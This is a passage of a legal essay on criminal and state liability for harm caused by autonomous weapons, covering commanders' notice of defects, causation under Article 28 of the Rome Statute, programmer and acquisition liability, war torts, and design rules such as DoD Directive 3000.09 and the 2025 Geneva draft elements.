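Akkuş (2023), in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict*, asks whether one robot's mistake gives notice about every robot with the same programming. In *Strugar*, the ICTY accepted that a subordinate's past offences can put a superior on notice of future ones. One soldier's crime is little evidence about the rest of his platoon, but weapons with identical software will probably make the same mistake with wet canvas. The report of that mistake therefore gives the commander notice about all her weapons that run this version.

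A report that an autonomous weapon is defective does not yet give a commander notice of a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander "should have known" of crimes if the weapon had misidentified civilian targets in training, or if technicians or journalists had reported a defect. Their conclusion follows only if the weapon itself can commit the crime. If the law requires a guilty human subordinate, the report matters mainly because it changes what the operator knows.

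On Friday it is raining, and the operator, who has read the report, sees covered farm trucks on the road. He launches anyway, and the weapon destroys two of them. Because the fault affects every wet canvas cover, he was close to virtually certain that the weapon would attack the trucks. A prosecutor now has a plausible underlying crime, and if the commander knew what he was about to do and let him launch, she knew in time to stop him.

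This result would change if the software confused only one wet truck in thirty, because the operator would then be at most reckless and the ICC would probably find no underlying crime. It would also change if the commander hid the report from the operator. He would then be innocent, so she could not be liable for a crime of his, although she might be directly liable for using an unwitting person to carry out the attack.

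The report may also stop at brigade headquarters. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison think senior commanders may rely on junior ones to control the troops, and that their main duty is to make sure the junior commanders are able to do so. A brigadier who received the report and did not pass it on would have failed in that duty. The captain who never received it could say she had no notice of the fault. Under the Rome Statute, however, a prosecutor could reply that she should have telephoned the technicians, since she knew they were investigating a strike that had killed a family.

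### Data that nobody can read

A court may infer actual knowledge from circumstances, but it cannot presume it. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of a cyber weapon that reports its selected targets to its commander before attacking. If it then attacks a civilian network, a court can reasonably infer that the commander knew. They would not draw this inference if the weapon's reports were incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage, and they doubt a court could draw it if the attack followed the report within nanoseconds.

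Bemba's case raised a similar problem with human reports. International Justice Monitor (2010) expected his lawyers to argue that he fulfilled his duty to know by receiving regular reports from the field, even though they lacked details of the alleged crimes. This is a reasonable defense against a charge of actual knowledge, but it is weaker if the commander had a duty to inquire, because reports that never mention civilians are a reason to ask for better ones.

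The same applies to a weapon that logs 200,000 lines of data on each flight, including one that records low confidence in the target's identification. The line may be in the commander's files, but it would hardly put anyone on notice, since reading the whole log might take one person weeks. A technician, though, might need only an afternoon to write a filter that flags low-confidence strikes, and the commander could be at fault for not asking for one. If the manufacturer has encrypted the logs, she cannot have them filtered, but she knows that she cannot check the weapon's targeting and can limit its use accordingly.

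Correct data can also fail to reach a commander. In 1988 an American warship with the Aegis air-defence system shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending, although Vuletić attributes the shootdown to mistaken identification by the system. A court should therefore establish what the commander saw or heard rather than assume she knew everything the system had recorded.

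Buchan and Tsagourias do not accept technical ignorance as an excuse. They expect commanders to learn their weapons' capabilities and limitations and to scrutinise the information the weapons provide. Akkuş objects that it is unrealistic to expect commanders to understand a weapon's programming deeply enough to foresee its crimes. Vuletić also doubts that most commanders have, or need, such advanced knowledge. SIPRI notes that humanitarian law does not explicitly require technical knowledge.

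This disagreement shrinks once we specify what the commander needs to understand. To keep the weapon away from farm trucks in the rain, she has to know that wet canvas causes it to make recognition errors, but not how its neural network processes an image. Being "not technical" does not excuse her for ignoring a plain warning. She has a better excuse if she receives forty pages of statistics without a summary, though she could have asked the technicians what the figures meant. Buchan and Tsagourias hold that a commander is not liable for a reasonable assessment that turns out to be wrong.

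Peter Margulies has proposed a stricter standard, "dynamic diligence", which Vuletić summarises. Commanders would have to ensure that trained people continually adjusted how the weapon and its users worked together, that the weapon's assessments complied with humanitarian law, and that its operating limits stayed flexible, with a presumption in favour of interpretable outputs. A commander who failed to meet any of these duties would automatically be liable. Vuletić objects that uniform technical standards would be hard to set, and that the proposal leaves unclear what happens if a commander does everything required and civilians still die. The preference for interpretable outputs is still sensible because it addresses opacity before launch. Vuletić thinks it will be possible to prove negligence mainly when a commander has breached a definite duty, such as maintaining the weapon or entrusting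 it to trained staff.

### Weapons that learn

Buchan and Tsagourias concede that it may be unreasonable to expect a commander to know what a learning weapon is about to do. They argue that she should not deploy a weapon if she cannot reliably predict its behaviour.

However, this rule is too broad, both as a test of knowledge and as a guide to deployment. A commander who knows that she cannot predict what a weapon will do has good reason to take precautions, but she does not necessarily know that a subordinate is about to commit a crime. Some unpredictability is also harmless, such as when nobody can predict which of several incoming missiles a gun that learns will shoot first over an empty sea.

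SIPRI distinguishes predictability from reliability, because a system that rarely fails may still fail in unpredictable ways. The weapon with the wet-canvas fault is unreliable in the rain, but its commander can predict the mistake and wait for dry weather. A weapon that erred only once in a thousand flights, for no discoverable reason, would be more reliable, but its commander would not know which conditions to avoid. A narrower, more useful rule would bar commanders from using a learning weapon where its unforeseen mistakes could kill civilians, unless some other limit, such as a confined area, protects those civilians.

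The "should have known" standard also implies that an inquiry could have revealed the danger. If the weapon learned on Friday morning to treat buses as troop carriers, a test on Thursday would not have shown it, so skipping that test did not cause the commander's ignorance. Her ignorance is much harder to excuse if the weapon had been learning in the field for a month and no one had retested it.

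### Knowing that a weapon sometimes errs

Van den Wyngaert and Morrison argue that awareness of a general risk is not knowledge. Every military operation carries some risk that troops will commit crimes, and in their view this calls only for general measures, such as discipline and proper rules of engagement. They read the words "about to commit" as implying an imminent and specific crime. They make one exception for a commander who is aware of an established pattern of crimes by particular subordinates.

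This is a sound approach to a weapon's error rate, but large numbers make it less comfortable. SIPRI asks whether an autonomous weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate. Let ten operators each launch a weapon that will encounter ten civilian trucks, with a 5 per cent chance of attacking each truck. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred trucks is hit is

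*1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent*

The chance that any one operator's launch will hit civilians is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, so no operator can be virtually certain that his own launch will do so. The commander who planned all ten launches can be virtually certain that civilians will be hit. On these facts, there may be no subordinate's crime for her to prevent, but her knowledge would still matter to whether she took proper precautions, and possibly to her own direct liability.

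### The meaning of "as a result of"

A commander may know of a crime, have some power to prevent it and do nothing, but the crime might have happened even if the commander had acted. The tribunals did not treat causation as a separate element of command responsibility. The words "as a result of" in the Rome Statute seem to require it, but the participants in the Bemba case disagreed about what those words meant.

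Amnesty International argued in 2009 that the words "as a result of" in Article 28 of the Rome Statute refer to the commander's responsibility and not to the crimes. On that reading, a commander is responsible because of her own failure, and no one has to prove that the failure caused the crimes. Judges Van den Wyngaert and Morrison also rejected a causal requirement, noting that the French and Chinese versions of Article 28 seem to connect the phrase with the commander's responsibility.

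The pre-trial judges required only a weak causal link. It was enough that the commander's omission had increased the risk of the crimes. They found a "but for" test impractical, because it would require determining whether the crimes would have happened if he had done his duty, and nobody can be certain what would have followed from an act that never took place. The defence wanted a stricter test than increased risk, and cited case law requiring the crimes to be the "certain" consequence of the omission, or a direct and reasonably foreseeable one.

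The trial judges held that "but for" causation would clearly suffice but was more than the law required. One of them, Steiner (2016), accepted the increased-risk test in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner* but held that a slight increase in risk was not enough. She required a high probability that the commander could have prevented the crime or changed how it was committed. She noted that national courts used different thresholds, including a "high degree of probability" in Brazil and "a risk of particular gravity" in France. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, the two dissenting appeal judges also adopted the high-probability test.

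Van den Wyngaert and Morrison objected that a commander who does nothing cannot have increased the risk, because he leaves it unchanged. By the same reasoning, a parent who stops feeding a child would not increase the child's risk of starving. Whether an omission increases risk depends on what it is compared with, and Steiner compares it with what someone with a duty to act was expected to do.

Their other, stronger objection is that a commander who fails to report a crime after it has happened cannot have caused it, yet Article 28 covers that failure too. The pre-trial judges answered that causation applies only to the duty to prevent, although an unpunished crime can make further crimes more likely. Steiner answered differently, reading the words "exercise control properly" as a separate and permanent duty that includes setting up and monitoring an effective reporting system. The captain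 might have breached this duty long before Friday if her unit had no procedure for passing on fault reports, but she would be liable only if she also failed to prevent, repress or report the crime.

The Bemba appeal did not settle the question of causation. According to the ICC's summary, the majority decided only two of Bemba's grounds of appeal, one of them in part. The judges gave conflicting views on causation in separate opinions.

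### An override that would only probably have worked

In the earlier example, an operator has deliberately aimed a munition at a bus, and his commander recognises what he is doing but never orders an abort. By the earlier calculation, the abort had about a 55 per cent chance of succeeding in time, or 92 per cent if someone at the controls could send it without asking. The commander's liability could therefore depend on the choice of test.

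| Reading of Article 28 | 55 per cent chance | 92 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Crime must be the certain consequence | Not met | Not met |
| Strict "but for" test | Not met | Probably not met |
| High probability of prevention | Not met | Probably met |
| Increased risk | Met | Met |
| No causal link required | Not needed | Not needed |

The strict test is demanding because the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the abort would have prevented the strike on the bus. Even if the abort had a 92 per cent chance of working, there is about one chance in twelve that the bus would have been hit anyway. Under the increased-risk test, the prosecution only has to prove that the abort had a real chance of working.

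Both extremes are unattractive. If any increase in risk were enough, a commander could be convicted of the killings for not trying an abort that had a 2 per cent chance of working. The high-probability test would acquit her even if she chose not to try an abort with a 55 per cent chance, which would more likely than not have saved the passengers. It would also give her less reason to use an unreliable override, even when using it has no drawbacks.

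Prosecutors can partly avoid the problem by relying on several omissions together. If a second officer's check would have caught 80 per cent of unlawful launches and the abort would have worked 55 per cent of the time, the two together would have prevented the crime in 91 per cent of cases, assuming their failures were independent. But each measure must have been one that a reasonable commander would have taken with the information she had at that point.

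The wording of the tests also matters if the operator would have used another weapon. The trial judges asked whether the crimes would have been committed "in the circumstances in which they were", and Steiner likewise referred to the manner of the crime. If the commander had withheld the munition and the operator had fired a mortar at the bus instead, the passengers might still have died, but in a different way. On this wording, her failure to withhold the munition could satisfy the causal requirement. It would not do so if the test were only whether the passengers would have survived.

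Buchan and Tsagourias propose a much simpler test for causation. They think a commander is causally linked to a crime if she had the material ability to prevent it and failed to do so. Detecting a fault in the code and not correcting it, for example, would establish the link. This avoids guesswork about what would have happened if she had acted, but it leaves causation with almost no separate role, because proof that she could have prevented the crime and didn't would always be enough.

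If causation has a separate role, a prosecutor who blames a commander for not inquiring must also show that an inquiry would have produced an answer in time to prevent the harm. Suppose the operator had chosen the victims of Monday's attack, and investigators would have needed until Wednesday to prove it. An inquiry alone would not have prevented a second attack on Tuesday, but taking him off duty during the inquiry would have.

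## Liability when the commander could not have prevented the harm

A court can acquit a commander under the material ability test and still punish whoever committed the crime. If an operator deliberately launches a weapon at refugees, and his commander neither expected it nor could have stopped him, a court can still convict the operator of a war crime. Cases are harder when the operator made an honest mistake, or when the only person who could have prevented the harm worked outside the chain of command.

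### Programmers and buyers as commanders

Suppose the company that makes the truck-hunting weapon can switch off any of its weapons by satellite. The enemy is jamming the unit's own radio link, so the commander cannot abort an attack, but an engineer at the company's headquarters can.

Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a programmer like this engineer as a commander, but only "under certain circumstances". They reason that the legal test is actual authority and that effective control need not be exclusive, so the engineer and the officer could both have effective control. This reasoning holds only if the weapon is the subordinate. If only people can be subordinates, the engineer resembles the air traffic officer who can close the airspace but is not the operator's superior.

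Scharf and Bazzy extend command much further, arguing that responsibility "must follow influence" and that developers, procurement officers and operators are all "de facto" commanders of different layers of a targeting system. In their view, software that filters targets before any officer sees them moves discretion to the people who chose its thresholds and training data. A developer who trains the software on images that reflect a prejudice about what terrorists look like may have more influence over who dies than an officer in the field.

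The Čelebići appeals judges held that substantial influence over the perpetrators is not enough to establish command, although influence is attractive as a moral basis for liability. A developer who set a threshold two years ago has influenced every strike since, but he may no longer have access to the system, and he can't stop a strike or discipline the crew. A procurement officer can refuse to buy a weapon but usually has no power over it after delivery.

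The rule fits the developers' managers better. Heller points out that if a programmer commits a war crime, company officials with effective control over the programmers could be liable as civilian superiors. Prosecutors would not have to identify the programmer, because the ICTY held in *Orić* that showing the perpetrators belonged to a group under the superior's control is enough. Prosecutors would still have to prove that someone in the group committed a crime and meet the stricter knowledge standard for civilian superiors.

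### Programmers, suppliers and weapons reviewers as criminals

Scholars dispute whether a programmer can commit a war crime. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) doubts it in most cases, because a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict and programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular war in mind. She cites the opposing view of Marta Bo, who argues that programmers help decide how a weapon will comply with the law, that this control continues while others use the weapon, and that programmers could be responsible if they could foresee the risk of a crime.

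Gaeta's objection is much weaker in a long war. An engineer who sends new targeting software to the front every week, knowing which city the drones will fly over, has an obvious link with the conflict, unlike someone who designed the camera five years earlier. Even the engineer would be liable only with the mental state that the crime requires, and most programming errors are made without it.

Scharf and Bazzy propose accessory liability as a second route. Their model is the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges held him liable under Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute for contributing to the crimes of a group with a common purpose, partly by supplying weapons. They did not find that he had carried out the crimes himself. Scharf and Bazzy would treat software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and convict the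 people who knowingly contributed to what it did.

But Katanga helped people who were committing crimes. Ohlin (2016) explains in *The Combatant's Stance* that an accomplice's liability derives from a principal's, so there must be a principal. If everyone who handled the weapon made an honest mistake, the only candidate is the software. The proposal then works only if a machine can be guilty, although Scharf and Bazzy say it does not require that. They would also extend liability to people who merely "should have known" what they were enabling, whereas Article 25(3)(d) requires an intentional contribution and, at a minimum, knowledge of the group's criminal intention. The Katanga judgment is a good precedent for convicting an official who keeps supplying drones to a unit he knows is hunting civilians, but a poor one for convicting an official who bought a defective drone.

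Jenks and Roff address the defective drone in *AI Enabled Weapons*. They argue that commanders cannot meet the "should have known" standard for systems that use artificial intelligence, and that responsibility should move to the people who reviewed the weapon and validated its compliance with the law. Under this "acquisition accountability", if violations by an approved weapon were objectively foreseeable, these acquisition officials "and not the commander" should face criminal liability. Jenks and Roff also want armed forces to teach commanders in which environments and at what risk they may use a system, since otherwise a commander's peers have no standard for judging whether she acted reasonably.

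This proposal would punish the officials for their own lack of diligence, not for the crimes of supposed subordinates, so it does not confuse influence with control. However, international law does not make that lack of diligence a crime. Gaeta mentions one possible basis for doing so, reading the duty to review new weapons in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I as binding individuals as well as states, but she does not explore the idea.

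The words "and not the commander" are also too strong. In the wet-canvas example, officials might have approved the weapon without the careful testing that would have revealed its fault. But the commander learned of the fault on Wednesday and could have kept the weapon on the ground in Friday's rain. The officials' carelessness does not excuse hers, and she needed no expertise in artificial intelligence to understand the warning.

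### Whose act the strike is

The person who launched the weapon is the most obvious candidate for direct liability. He might object that the strike was the weapon's act, not his own, because he never chose the target. Gaeta and Ohlin both reject this defence, for different reasons.

Gaeta regards an autonomous weapon as a tool, however unpredictable it is. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes*, which guides the court's judges, separates the act of directing an attack from the circumstance that its object was civilian. Gaeta argues that the user performs the act by launching the weapon, whatever its software then does. If a fault sends the weapon towards civilians, that affects the circumstance and raises a question about the user's state of mind, just as it would with a faulty missile.

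As a civilian parallel, she cites a 2019 crash near Los Angeles in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver. The parallel is only partial, because the driver had a duty to watch the road. The operator of a weapon without a radio link can do nothing after launch, so any fault of his must lie in the decision to launch.

Ohlin argues that a commander could commit a crime through an autonomous weapon. He builds on a theory that the German jurist Claus Roxin drew from the case of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps through a large bureaucracy. Roxin held that a leader can commit a crime *through* an organisation. The organisation must carry out his orders as a matter of course, and its members must be replaceable, though they may have considerable discretion over how to do their part.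 Lawyers used to compare such organisations to machines, and Ohlin reverses the comparison. An autonomous weapon, like such an organisation, executes orders automatically, has replaceable parts and exercises some discretion.

The theory of indirect perpetration once required that the person or organisation through which the crime was committed be innocent, but the Rome Statute allows conviction for a crime committed "through another person" whether or not that person is criminally responsible. Ohlin concludes that a commander's guilt does not depend on whether the weapon is a moral agent.

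That conclusion is useful, but the Statute says "another person", and a weapon is not a person. Gaeta's account avoids this problem by treating the weapon as a tool, so the person who uses it commits the crime himself. Ohlin's theory also requires control over whether the crime will occur. A commander who sends a weapon to kill villagers has that control, but a commander whose weapon malfunctions controlled only whether an attack took place.

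### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge by default. A person intends an act if he means to do it, and intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An operator who launches a weapon over a road almost always intends to launch it, so his guilt depends on what he knew about the people on the road.

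Courts have not all required the same knowledge. Gaeta reads the ICTY's trial judgment in *Galić*, a case about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, as requiring intent for the attack but only recklessness about the victims' civilian status. A Bosnian court later followed this approach. The *Elements of Crimes*, by contrast, require intent for both.

If the operator in the earlier example knows that his launch has a 40 per cent chance of hitting civilians and launches anyway for no pressing reason, a court that follows *Galić* might well convict him. The ICC probably would not, because 40 per cent is far from virtual certainty.

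Ohlin describes two arguments for bringing recklessness into Article 30. The first treats *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it, as a form of intent. Civil-law lawyers often take this view, while common-law lawyers usually confine intent to purpose and knowledge. The second argument relies on the phrase "unless otherwise provided", which some scholars read as admitting lower standards from customary law. Either argument would be difficult to win at the ICC, whose appeals judges have insisted on virtual certainty.

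Gaeta, following Bo, notes that the strict reading would leave most indiscriminate attacks unpunished at the ICC, including attacks not aimed at any specific military target. The Statute expressly covers attacks whose civilian harm is clearly excessive, but only in wars between states.

The commander who planned ten such launches can be virtually certain that at least one will hit civilians, but not that any particular one will. Article 30 does not settle whether a court may treat the ten launches as a single attack. If it may, an officer becomes more likely to be guilty as she plans more launches at the same risk. Otherwise, she can escape liability by dividing one operation into many small ones.

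A weapon's record can also be evidence of what the person who launched it knew. Gaeta thinks a person who attacks with a weapon that has already struck the wrong targets might be acting with intent. This is persuasive if the fault recurs in known conditions, as with wet canvas, and much less so after one unexplained failure.

Ohlin expects reckless deployment to be far more common than deliberate crime, and thinks international law is badly equipped to deal with it. National legal systems usually distinguish murder from manslaughter, but international criminal law has no such lesser offence, so a court must either acquit a reckless commander or convict her of the same crime as someone who meant to kill civilians. He thinks a lighter sentence would not fully solve this, because the name of the crime should also reflect how guilty she was. He considers convicting her as an accomplice, but that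 would again require the machine to be guilty as the principal. He prefers a new offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime, although he doubts that the ICC's member states will adopt one soon.

There is little support for convicting the person who launched the weapon of a war crime if that person was less than reckless. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) predicts that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations of humanitarian law without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and thinks nobody should be criminally liable in those cases.

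### The responsibility of the state

A state's responsibility does not depend on whether one of its officers could have prevented the harm. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own, and the armed forces are such an organ. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". If a jammed radio link kept a captain from stopping an attack, she may not be liable, but the attack is still attributable to her state.

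The lawyer Bérénice Boutin questions whether this holds for weapons that no operator can stop. She argues that a state is responsible only if human conduct caused the breach, and that merely deploying a fully autonomous weapon is too weakly linked to the breach. She proposes treating the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control.

Gaeta finds this unnecessary and inconsistent. Boutin accepts that a state is responsible for a supervised weapon whose operator can hardly intervene, because officials decided to deploy it. But officials also decide to deploy a weapon that nobody can stop. More fundamentally, the Commission deliberately left causation out of its rules on attribution, which depends on whether a person acted for the state, not on whether he physically caused the breach. Gaeta's argument is stronger, because otherwise a state could reduce its responsibility by removing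 the abort function.

A state is responsible for an attack only if the attack is attributable to it and broke a rule. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake, as in Pacholska's example of the villagers, violates the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta thinks such a mistake makes no difference under many of the rules, and that a state could not easily plead *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event. But she acknowledges that states disclose little about how they conduct attacks, so victims may be unable to prove a violation.

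Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, wants states to be held responsible alongside individuals. He warns that once weapons act too fast for effective supervision, prosecutors may find it impossible to prove a guilty mind. He adds that criminal trials come after the deaths, whereas a state that expects to be held responsible for its weapons has a reason to design them better.

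### War torts and strict liability

In a 2016 article, Crootof develops state responsibility into what she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Under her proposal, states would pay for serious violations of humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime. She compares these weapons to the factories and railways that prompted modern tort law.

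This still requires a violation, and there may not be one if a weapon kills a family by accident after its users took every feasible precaution. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) therefore also includes harm from lawful acts, whatever the weapon. She points out that no one is currently liable under international law for lawful but unintended harm in war, however many civilians it injures.

Suing the manufacturer is a less promising alternative. The legal blog Rethinking SLIC notes that tort claims do not require the mental element of a crime, so they might succeed where a prosecution would fail. But Human Rights Watch (2015) lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product-liability law among the obstacles. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who studies military robots, contrasts weapons with self-driving cars, for which companies such as Volvo intended to accept strict liability.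 He told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, "You don't really have liability in war". An army can sue the supplier of a bad product, but a civilian whom it wrongly targeted is in a much weaker position.

Some writers would introduce strict liability into criminal law. According to Scharf and Bazzy, Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake would make participation in a military system that uses artificial intelligence enough for criminal responsibility. The precedent is the ICTY's extended form of joint criminal enterprise, under which a member of a criminal group is criminally responsible for foreseeable crimes that other members committed beyond the plan.

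Scharf and Bazzy raise several objections to strict liability. Convicting people of grave crimes without fault abandons the moral basis of criminal law, and the Rome Statute requires a guilty mind. The precedent doesn't support strict liability, since it requires the further crimes to be foreseeable. Critics have called the doctrine "guilt by association", the ICC has never applied it, and the court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders in Cambodia found that customary law had not recognised it in 1975. Strict liability would also need a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute. States are reluctant to accept new limits, and Scharf and Bazzy worry that negotiations could weaken the Geneva Conventions.

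These are good reasons not to imprison anyone without proof of fault, but most of them do not apply to making states pay. Compensating a family does not label an officer a war criminal. A national parliament could set up a scheme for claims against its own armed forces without renegotiating any treaty, although an international system of war torts would face the political difficulties that Scharf and Bazzy describe.

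Strict liability for states would also fall on the body that controls the things the captain could not, such as the test range, the length of the training course and the choice of radio. Scharf and Bazzy themselves observe that fault-based liability can encourage developers to remain ignorant of how their systems work. A state that must pay whether or not it knew of a defect gains nothing by failing to look for one. But the incentive to look will be weak if the payments are small compared with the cost of a war, and a payment does not express the condemnation that a conviction would.

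### The dispute over the accountability gap

Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons would create gaps in both direct and command responsibility. It cites the absence of a guilty mind and the number of people involved. Programmers, reviewers, operators and commanders could each blame the others, and prosecutors might struggle to prove who was responsible even for a deliberate crime.

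Heller thinks critics overstate the gap. A deliberate order or a malicious program would probably leave traces in the weapon's records, and having many people involved can help a prosecutor, who needs only one of them to have known enough. He compares genuine accidents to human mistakes. When a soldier destroys an ambulance that he sincerely takes for a tank, no one is guilty of a war crime either. Critics who want to ban autonomous weapons because of the gap must therefore show that the weapons would make it larger.

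Heller finds only one narrow liability gap specific to autonomous weapons. It arises when a human is responsible for the crime, nobody can identify him, and his group is outside any military or civilian chain of command. An example might be an anonymous volunteer who contributed malicious code to an open software project. Heller expects such cases to be extremely rare.

The two sides are partly counting different things. In a hypothetical year, soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and wrongly kill civilians in ten of them. In four of the ten, someone knew who the victims were and can stand trial, so nobody is criminally liable for the other six. Autonomous weapons then replace the soldiers and wrongly kill civilians in only five of 1,000 attacks, but nobody is liable for any of the five because no human looked at the targets. The share of wrongful attacks for which nobody is liable has risen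 from 60 to 100 per cent, as Human Rights Watch would fear, although their number has fallen from six to five, which supports Heller.

These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones. The result also depends on how often armies attack. If cheap autonomous weapons lead the same army to launch 2,000 attacks a year, the number without a culprit rises to ten. Heller himself believes the weapons will make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer of their soldiers will die. His comparison of one attack with another is fair, but it could hide a growing number of deaths for which no one is held responsible.

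His argument also concerns whether to ban the weapons, which is a separate question from what their victims should receive. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) focuses on the victims' right to a remedy, and argues that opaque software makes it harder to trace the cause of a failure and assign responsibility. A victim's family gains nothing from learning that it would have had no remedy against a soldier either. Crootof's later proposal addresses this problem because it would compensate civilians for unintended harm whether a soldier or an autonomous weapon caused it.

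## Rules that require commanders to have means of prevention

Unlike compensation, rules on how armed forces design and buy weapons apply before anyone is killed, and they partly determine what a court can later expect of a commander. If an army buys drones without radio links, no captain will be able to recall one. Suppose an operator launches such a drone at refugees and his captain finds out a minute later. She has a complete defence to the charge that she should have aborted the attack, but she might have been guilty if the army had paid for a radio link.

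The material ability test sets no minimum for how much power a commander must have to prevent harm. She answers only for the power she has, and her army decides how much that is. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, observed in April 2026 that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service. A rule on weapon design can therefore affect whether a commander is convicted, even if the criminal law stays the same.

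### The American directive

The central rule of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American diplomats say the vagueness is deliberate. As the Lieber Institute explains their position, a system that shoots down drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city.

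The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it allows approval of weapons that choose their own targets. It also does not clearly require an override. The Lieber Institute reads the standard as requiring commanders to be able to intervene and override when necessary, but the directive treats weapons with an override as only one type of autonomous weapon.

Two US Department of Defense provisions come close to requiring commanders to have a means of prevention. Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions, and the department's ethical principles call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A drone that its crew can switch off only before take-off would probably satisfy the first provision but not the second. Neither specifies how quickly deactivation must work, or whether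 it must work under jamming.

The directive is more specific about limits that apply without human intervention. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise break off or ask the operator for further input. This helps if the weapon strays, but not if the operator has deliberately drawn the search area over refugees, because the weapon is then staying within the limits he set. The wording assumes that the commander and operator have the same intentions, although command responsibility matters most when their intentions differ.

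Verification, validation and realistic testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also check that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. In the earlier example, where the lock could no longer read the list of protected roads, this check should have caught the fault before the operator came on duty. Before a weapon enters service, tests must also show that technicians can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, such as attacks on trucks that have wet canvas covers.

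Under the directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. The exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships covers only attacks on materiel, so a gun that selects human targets needs the full review. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, so it excludes the weapons that led Buchan and Tsagourias to extend command responsibility.

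A prosecutor could use the directive to establish who had which powers, although breaking it is not a war crime. It requires the armed services to certify that operators have had the necessary training. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a field such as transport, must use each weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval. If a combatant commander sent a weapon approved only for use at sea into a town, the prosecution could name a specific limit that he had the power to respect. A captain whose weapon entered service under a waiver could use the same documents to show what she had not received.

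The 2023 text may no longer be in force. The memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite, and President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to complete it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*. The aim was to adopt artificial intelligence faster while preserving the chain of command and operational authority. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline and what, if anything, it changed. A court judging a strike in 2025 would still look to the 2023 version to learn what the commander's superiors required at the time.

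### The draft elements in Geneva

In 2023 states asked the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group worked from a document that its Dutch chair revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures states should take to ensure it.

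| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it would give a commander |
|---|---|
| Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing the legal obligations | An identifiable superior and subordinates |
| Ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Power to confine the attack before launch |
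| Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning | Assurance that the limits she set will still apply |
| Ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism | Possibly an override |
| Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to military objects | Protection for civilians that needs no intervention |

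Because the fourth measure says "and/or", a drone that destroys itself after forty minutes would comply even if nobody could stop it before then. Self-destruction limits how long the weapon is dangerous, which may save lives, but it doesn't help a commander who learns of a crime halfway through the flight to stop it.

The draft also says that states "should" ensure these measures, which is weaker than "must", though its language is stronger elsewhere. It prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, and says states "must" ensure individual accountability, including by operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. It adds that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that humanitarian law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. These two statements support Spadaro's view that a weapon cannot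 be a subordinate, although states had agreed to the wording only provisionally.

The remaining clauses cover much of what a commander would need to use her powers. States should test weapons in realistic simulations, train the chain of command in what the weapons can and cannot do, and provide interfaces that people can understand. They must also have internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents. If an army did all this, its commanders would have fewer excuses for not knowing about a fault.

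The group changed the text again before adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), so the December draft shows what states were negotiating rather than what they accepted. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that "important paragraphs" were missing, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

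Companies make many of the design choices, but *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) finds that the 2026 report places few direct obligations on them. A state can partly make up for this by writing the measures into its contracts with companies.

### Control over the weapon or over its effects

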